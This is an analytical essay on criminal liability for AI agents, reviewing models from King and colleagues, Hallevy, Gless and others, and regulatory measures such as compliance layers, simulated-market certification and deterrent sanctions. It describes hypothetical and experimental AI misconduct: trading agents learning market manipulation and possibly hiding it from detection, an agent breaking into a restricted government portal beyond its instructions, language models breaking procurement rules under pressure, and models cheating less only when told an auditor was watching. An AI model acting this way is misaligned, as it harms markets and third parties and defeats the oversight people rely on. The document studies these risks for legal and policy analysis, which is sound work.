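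By analogy with accomplice liability, an English court would probably convict the bank robot's programmer of manslaughter. To convict the programmer of murder, the jury would have to find that they intended the robot to kill or seriously injure anyone who resisted. The analogy is doubtful, though, because an accomplice needs a principal offender, and the robot is one only if the law accepts that AI systems can be directly liable.

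King and colleagues compare both this model and command responsibility to *respondeat superior*, the rule that a master is liable for what a servant does. They quote Floridi on the Roman law that made owners responsible for damage their slaves caused. The comparison identifies the right kind of defendant but misstates the reason for liability. Under Hallevy's model, a programmer is liable only for carelessness, while *respondeat superior* is much closer to strict liability because it applies however carefully the master chose and supervised the servant.

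*If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) describes a criminal version in American federal law. A corporation is guilty of an employee's offence if the employee acted on its behalf, for its benefit and within the scope of the job. Some states follow the more restrictive Model Penal Code, which for many offences gives the corporation a defence if the senior manager in charge took due care to prevent the offence. With that defence, the rule comes close to a negligence standard.

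### How much care is enough?

The natural-probable-consequence model depends heavily on what a reasonable developer or user would have foreseen and done. King and colleagues say that a suitable definition of negligence will be "crucial", because otherwise a complete ban on artificial agents may look like the only solution. They don't offer a definition, but they cite Gless and colleagues, who come closer to one.

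Gless and colleagues use "operator" to mean a producer, programmer or owner. An operator knows that a learning robot will do things nobody can predict in detail. Gless and colleagues reject the argument that the operator is therefore never negligent because the machine acted on its own. They compare the operator to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. The manager can't use the tiger's unpredictability as an excuse, because that is the reason for the cage. It might also seem that the operator is always negligent, because some harm was foreseeable.

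Gless and colleagues oppose automatic liability because many robots benefit society. They would convict operators only if they neglected reasonable measures to control the risk. German product law indicates what those measures are. A producer must meet current scientific and technical standards and test the product before selling it. Afterwards, the producer must monitor customers' complaints and, where necessary, issue warnings, recall the product or stop selling it. A producer who fails to do this may be guilty of causing injury or death by omission, even if it was legal to put the product on the market.

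For a learning system, the duties after release may matter most. Unlike a loose tiger, whose behaviour is roughly predictable, such a system may act in ways that nobody has thought of. The developer cannot test for that behaviour before release but can watch for it afterwards and stop it.

English law is more lenient to developers when somebody dies. Gross negligence manslaughter requires very serious carelessness and an obvious, serious risk of death that was reasonably foreseeable at the time. In *R v Rose* (2017), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of an optometrist who had failed to look at images that would have revealed a boy's fatal condition. The court held that foreseeability depended on what the optometrist knew at the time, not on what a proper examination would have revealed. A developer who skipped the safety tests could likewise argue that nothing had yet pointed to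 a risk of death. Williams's worry about people who avoid finding out what their systems do therefore still applies even when the law requires only negligence. Making it an offence to release an untested system would address that worry more directly.

The careless person may also be hard to identify. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam (2022), in *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, imagine a company whose 2,000 programmers develop a self-driving car. The company buys the hardware from a cheap manufacturer with a history of safety violations, and the car kills a woman. They argue that Hallevy's models don't cover the manufacturer because he discusses only programmers and users. That reading is too strict, since his reasoning about negligence applies equally to someone who fits bad brakes. Their stronger point is that a prosecutor would struggle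 to trace a fault to one programmer among 2,000. Williams adds that the fault may lie in what the system learned after the programmers had finished.

Prosecutors may then charge whoever was nearest to the machine. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Marta Bo recounts in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) that prosecutors charged the safety driver and dropped the investigation of Uber. The driver had been watching a television programme on a phone. But federal investigators found that the software's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, though such crossings were surely foreseeable. Bo ties programmers' criminal responsibility to "meaningful human control" over the machine, a test that at least draws attention to design decisions like this one.

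### The trading agent under each model

Suppose again that a firm's trading agent learns on its own to place false orders, and that the offence requires an intention to deceive. The table gives the result under each model. For comparison, it treats command responsibility as if it applied to firms.

| What the firm intended or knew | Perpetration-by-another | Command responsibility | Natural-probable-consequence |
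|---|---|---|---|
| It wanted the false orders | Liable | Not needed | Not needed |
| It wanted lawful profit, but noticed the false orders and let the agent continue | Probably liable from then on | Liable | Not needed |
| It ignored test results that pointed to false orders | Probably not liable | Liable | Reckless, but liable only if recklessness is enough for the offence |
| It ran no tests, though a careful firm would have | Not liable | Liable if tests would have revealed the problem | Negligent, but liable only if negligence is enough for the offence |
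| It tested carefully and found nothing | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| It planned to spread false rumours about a share, and the agent placed false orders as well | Liable for the rumours only | Liable for the false orders if it should have known | Liable for both on Hallevy's version, if the false orders were foreseeable |

The firm that ran no tests is the hardest case for the survey. King and colleagues say the natural-probable-consequence model can handle emergent market manipulation. But Hallevy makes a careless programmer liable only where an offence of negligence exists, which excludes any offence that requires an intention to deceive. The model would work here only if legislators created an offence of careless or reckless manipulation.

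Command responsibility covers more of these firms because it can make a negligent superior liable for a crime that itself requires intention. The rule is severe, so there is good reason to be wary of extending it from war crimes to trading.

### An agent that breaks into a computer system

Computer crime raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a company sends an AI agent to collect public health statistics, and the agent bypasses a barrier and enters a restricted data portal run by the Australian government. Nobody told it to do this, and the company reports the break-in only months later. These facts alone do not establish that anyone committed a crime.

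The most obvious offence is unauthorised access to restricted data. Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a person commits it by intentionally causing access that they know is unauthorised. Perpetration-by-another would require someone who wanted the agent to enter the portal without permission. There is probably no such person, since the agent went beyond its instructions.

The natural-probable-consequence model looks more promising but would often fail. A developer who gives an agent a goal and internet access might well foresee that it will get round a barrier. But carelessness is not enough for this offence, and Hallevy's model applies only if the legal system has a matching offence of negligence. His article offers the model as a solution to a similar case, in which security software learns to enter websites that it classifies as dangerous and to destroy programs there.

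Command responsibility does not apply to a software company in peacetime, but if it did, the main question would be what happened after the breach. If a company learned that its agent had broken into a government system and left it running with the same access, it could hardly argue that a second break-in was unforeseeable. The Rome Statute also requires commanders who learn of a crime to stop it or refer it to the authorities. Under a similar rule for companies, a delay in reporting the break-in could count against the company, depending on when it found out and whether the break-in was a crime.

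## What did the survey propose besides liability models?

The liability models all apply after an offence has happened. King and colleagues also review measures that could prevent the offence, or at least help investigators connect it to a person. They discuss most of these under emergence and monitoring, and rarely explain how they would help a prosecutor. Several would help a good deal, usually by giving a particular person a duty and letting a court check whether they met it.

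### Limits on autonomy

A legislature can reduce unexpected behaviour by restricting how much an agent may do alone. The survey's example is Germany, which created special areas where companies could test self-driving cars, as long as the cars stayed below an unacceptable level of autonomy. The aim was to collect enough data to decide on wider rules. The example comes from Pagallo's *From Automation to Autonomous Systems* (2017), which also describes a scale of autonomy that the US Department of Transportation used in 2016. At level 0 a human does all the driving, and at level 5 the system can drive in any conditions a human could.

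A limit like this makes it easier to show fault when nobody foresaw the crime. If a company runs a car above the permitted level of autonomy and the car kills someone, the breach is good evidence of carelessness, even if nobody could have predicted exactly how the car would fail. Limits work less well for trading software, because an agent needs no more autonomy to place a false order than an honest one.

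Germany has since gone beyond test areas with a 2021 law that lets driverless vehicles operate on public roads within approved areas, under a human "technical supervisor" who must be able to deactivate them. Naming a supervisor eases the problem of many hands, although the supervisor, like the Uber safety driver, could be blamed for a design fault.

### Software that checks plans against the law

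If the law allows more autonomy, King and colleagues suggest it should require technical safeguards in return. One is a "run-time legal compliance layer", which compares an agent's plan with legal rules that developers have written in a form a program can process. The layer removes or changes any part of the plan that would break a rule. When several agents work together, it can also change a plan that is harmless alone if the combined result would be unlawful. Some researchers use temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or never happen, to prove that an agent will keep to the rules. Such a proof holds only as far as the formal model matches the real world.

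Arkin's proposal that machines refuse criminal orders is one version of this idea. A compliance layer would mainly help with negligence, since a developer who left out a compulsory layer would have breached a clear duty. It would be hardest to build for offences that depend on intention. Placing and cancelling a trading order is usually lawful, so a layer meant to block spoofing would have to check whether the agent planned the cancellation from the start, which may not be detectable in a large neural network.

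Hildebrandt has a related objection to compliance layers. People can break an ordinary legal rule and then defend themselves, but code that makes the violation impossible lacks "the possibility of contesting its application in a court of law". For example, a driver can cross a solid white line to avoid a child and argue afterwards that it was necessary. If software stops the car from crossing the line, there is no violation and no trial, so no judge considers whether the rule should have had an exception. The objection is serious for software that controls what people can do, but it matters less for a trading agent, whose owner loses only a trade and can still challenge the regulation that required the layer.

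A simpler substitute for a compliance layer is to state the rule in a language model's instructions. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested this in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* on twelve models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the relevant certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800. When the instructions stated that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time. When the instructions stated only that the regulation existed and was weakly enforced, and an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an order to obey all laws whatever the user asked brought only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, back to full compliance.

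A compliance layer, as the survey uses the term, sits outside the agent's own decision and can block it, so this is not a test of one. It is still a good reason to build one, because the rule is clear enough that a few lines of ordinary code could reject every uncertified supplier.

### Testing in a simulated market

A compliance layer is useless if the owner doesn't install it. King and colleagues therefore discuss a proposal by Dave Cliff and Linda Northrop for regulators to act as "certification authorities" for trading algorithms. The regulator would run each new algorithm in a simulation of the whole market and check its effect on other traders before letting the owner use it with real money. Private companies could pay for the simulator as a common good. An owner who ignores the law could also ignore certification, so the scheme needs exchanges to reject uncertified algorithms.

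Certification would help establish what a firm knew. If an agent placed false orders in simulation and the firm used it anyway, the firm could hardly claim ignorance. A firm whose agent passed would have evidence that it took care.

The main objection to simulation is that it predicts specific events poorly because markets are chaotic. King and colleagues reply that it only has to show that some kind of unexpected behaviour is possible. That is a fair reply if the aim is prevention, but it helps a prosecutor less, because a warning that some sort of manipulation might occur may be too general to prove that the firm foresaw the manipulation that took place. A simulation can also only show behaviour that its designers have made possible, and an agent that keeps learning after certification may no longer behave as it did when it passed.

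European Union rules in force since January 2018 contain a weaker version of the idea. Trading venues must require their member firms to certify that they have tested their algorithms for the risk of disorderly trading. The firms do the testing themselves, which is cheaper for the regulator but gives them some reason not to test thoroughly.

### Traces and watermarks

Other measures are meant to help trace the person behind a crime, which is difficult in cases like the smugglers' unmanned submarine. Manufacturers could leave identifying marks in hardware, and suppliers could put fingerprints in AI software that other people build into their products. The survey gives the example of Adobe's voice-replication software, which places a watermark in the audio it generates.

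A watermark identifies the tool. To identify the offender, investigators also need the maker's records of who bought or used it, and even those don't show what that person intended. The bigger limit is that nobody knows or controls everyone who makes such tools. King and colleagues point out that an outside developer may reproduce Adobe's technology, and a criminal developer has no reason to reproduce the watermark. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required providers of AI-generated content to put their name or code in each file's metadata. This will probably catch careless offenders, but metadata is easy to remove.

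King and colleagues describe a feedback loop for offences that spread across several systems. For example, a social network would pass relevant posts to a stock market, whose operators would report back any that belonged to a scheme to inflate a share price. King and colleagues also report two incompatible remedies for psychological risks: restricting humanlike robots that let users simulate crimes, or programming such robots to discourage the abuse.

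### A ban

King and colleagues report that "some suggest" banning artificial agents altogether when crime may emerge from them and nobody can tell which programmer was responsible. They cite *Policing Police Robots* (2016), by the American legal scholar Elizabeth Joh. The article opens with the Dallas police, who in July 2016 used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a man who had shot five officers dead. Joh asks what rules should govern future police robots that can use force with some independence, and whether to "prohibit some uses" of them. The survey broadens this to a possible ban on any agent from which crime might emerge.

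A ban would make liability much simpler. The prosecutor would have to prove only that the defendant deployed a banned agent, not that anyone foresaw the harm. But King and colleagues argue that a ban would discourage people from designing agents that are safer than humans. If self-driving cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers, banning them because they sometimes kill unpredictably would lead to more deaths. This argument is much weaker for an armed police robot or an interrogation robot, where the benefit is less obvious and the machine may harm people by design. Even for interrogation robots, King and colleagues think limits on use are more likely than a ban.

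Legislators have been reluctant to ban even armed robots. Governing, an American magazine on state and local government, reports that a Massachusetts bill against weaponised robots failed in the 2023–2024 session. California's governor vetoed a similar bill, arguing that police sometimes need remotely operated robots to deliver less-lethal force.

Sachoulidou discusses a narrower alternative, a new offence of releasing an AI system that has unlimited scope to learn and no sufficient safeguards. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the release caused any particular harm. Sachoulidou warns that such an offence might stall useful development and criminalise too much, and that most EU countries produce little AI and probably lack the expertise to draft the offence. Still, it looks better than a ban, because a developer could comply by adding safeguards. Sachoulidou also presents an alternative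 to the offence, "permissible risk", under which society accepts that nobody is guilty if harm occurs despite every reasonable precaution.

### Deterring the machine

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *'Hard AI Crime'*, focus on cases where no human is guilty. They define an AI crime as conduct that an AI agent performs intentionally and that would be a crime if a human did it with the required mental state. This is narrower than the survey's definition, which includes people using AI as a tool. An AI crime is "hard" if no human can be held criminally responsible under current law. The agent must have chosen, without human involvement, how to reach a goal, and the people behind it must neither have intended the crime nor been reasonably able to foresee it. If the offence requires a specific aim, the agent must have had that aim.

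"Artificial Intelligence Crime" illustrates the boundary with Navinder Sarao, who used a trading algorithm for spoofing from his parents' house in Britain and contributed to the 2010 "flash crash" of American share prices. His case was straightforward because the algorithm carried out his own plan. It would have been hard if a self-learning agent, told only to maximise profit, had worked out the same strategy alone.

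Nerantzi and Sartor think such an agent can have intentions, but responds only to reasons of self-interest and so cannot deserve blame. They would leave the rules on human guilt as they are and try to deter the agent. They base this on the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which an offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Critics of the theory object that real criminals rarely calculate like this, and that the state should not use people merely as a means of deterring crime. Neither objection applies to a program that calculates and has no moral rights.

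The proposed agent has a utility function, a formula that scores each possible outcome, and picks the action with the highest expected score. The law sets a sanction larger than the gain from the crime, and the agent counts that sanction against the crime when scoring it. In the example given, manipulating the market earns 10 points, being detected loses 2 points through damage to reputation, and honest trading earns 2.

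| Action | Score if detected (20% chance) | Score if undetected (80% chance) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate, no sanction | 8 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Manipulate, sanction of 100 | −92 | 10 | −10.4 |
| Trade honestly | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the sanction, honest trading is the better choice for the agent, but this result depends heavily on the 20% chance of detection. If the agent estimates that chance at below about 8%, manipulation becomes the better choice again, so the agent has a reason to learn to hide it. The survey quotes a warning that manipulative algorithms "may be impossible to detect in practice". A much larger sanction would help, but Nerantzi and Sartor want to avoid extreme sanctions, partly because an agent may occasionally be justified in breaking a rule and partly because the system might penalise the wrong agent. Designers could also fix the agent's estimate of detection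 at 100%, but that would be close to an ordinary prohibition expressed as a number.

Nerantzi and Sartor accept that a law-following agent is feasible, and even suggest a hybrid that treats homicide as absolutely forbidden and lesser offences as heavily penalised. They prefer sanctions to programmed prohibitions partly because one mechanism is simpler than two, and partly because sanctions could also handle civil law, where breaking a contract and paying damages is sometimes the efficient choice. These are reasonable engineering considerations, but they are not very persuasive for market manipulation, which they want to eliminate completely.

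Another weakness is that few agents have a utility function of this kind. Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledged in 2024 that such agents were rare and mostly confined to laboratories. Language models may react to penalties differently. In the purchasing experiment, Okamoto and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the rule was a plain requirement. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. A likely audit and a $7,200 fine brought it back to 100%. A large enough expected penalty therefore worked on this model, as the theory predicts, but a small one was worse than none, apparently because the model treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. Five of the twelve models complied every time despite the small fine.

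The prospect of detection also affects models differently. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which some models received a note that a human auditor would review every change to a file. With the note, Kimi K3's cheating rate fell from 95% to 43%, while the rates for DeepSeek and Qwen did not change.

The deterrence proposal depends on people, even though it appears to be the opposite of the survey's preference for placing liability on them. A sanction has no effect on an agent unless somebody has designed the agent to take it into account. Nerantzi and Sartor would therefore require deployers to maintain a compliance mechanism where suitable technology exists, while keeping existing human liability in place. They leave the criminal liability of people who fail to install one as a question for later research. The *AI Crime* project at the Max Planck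 Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law takes up that question and suggests that the only people punished should be those who omit the mechanism or delegate carelessly to an agent. This is close to the negligence standard King and colleagues wanted, but it defines the duty more clearly.

The two approaches differ most when a firm installs the mechanism and tests its agent properly, but the agent still manipulates the market. Nerantzi and Sartor would convict nobody, though the firm might have to pay the sanction. Under Floridi's faultless responsibility, the firm would still be responsible. That has some merit if the penalty is only a fine, because the firm chose to use the agent and took the profits.
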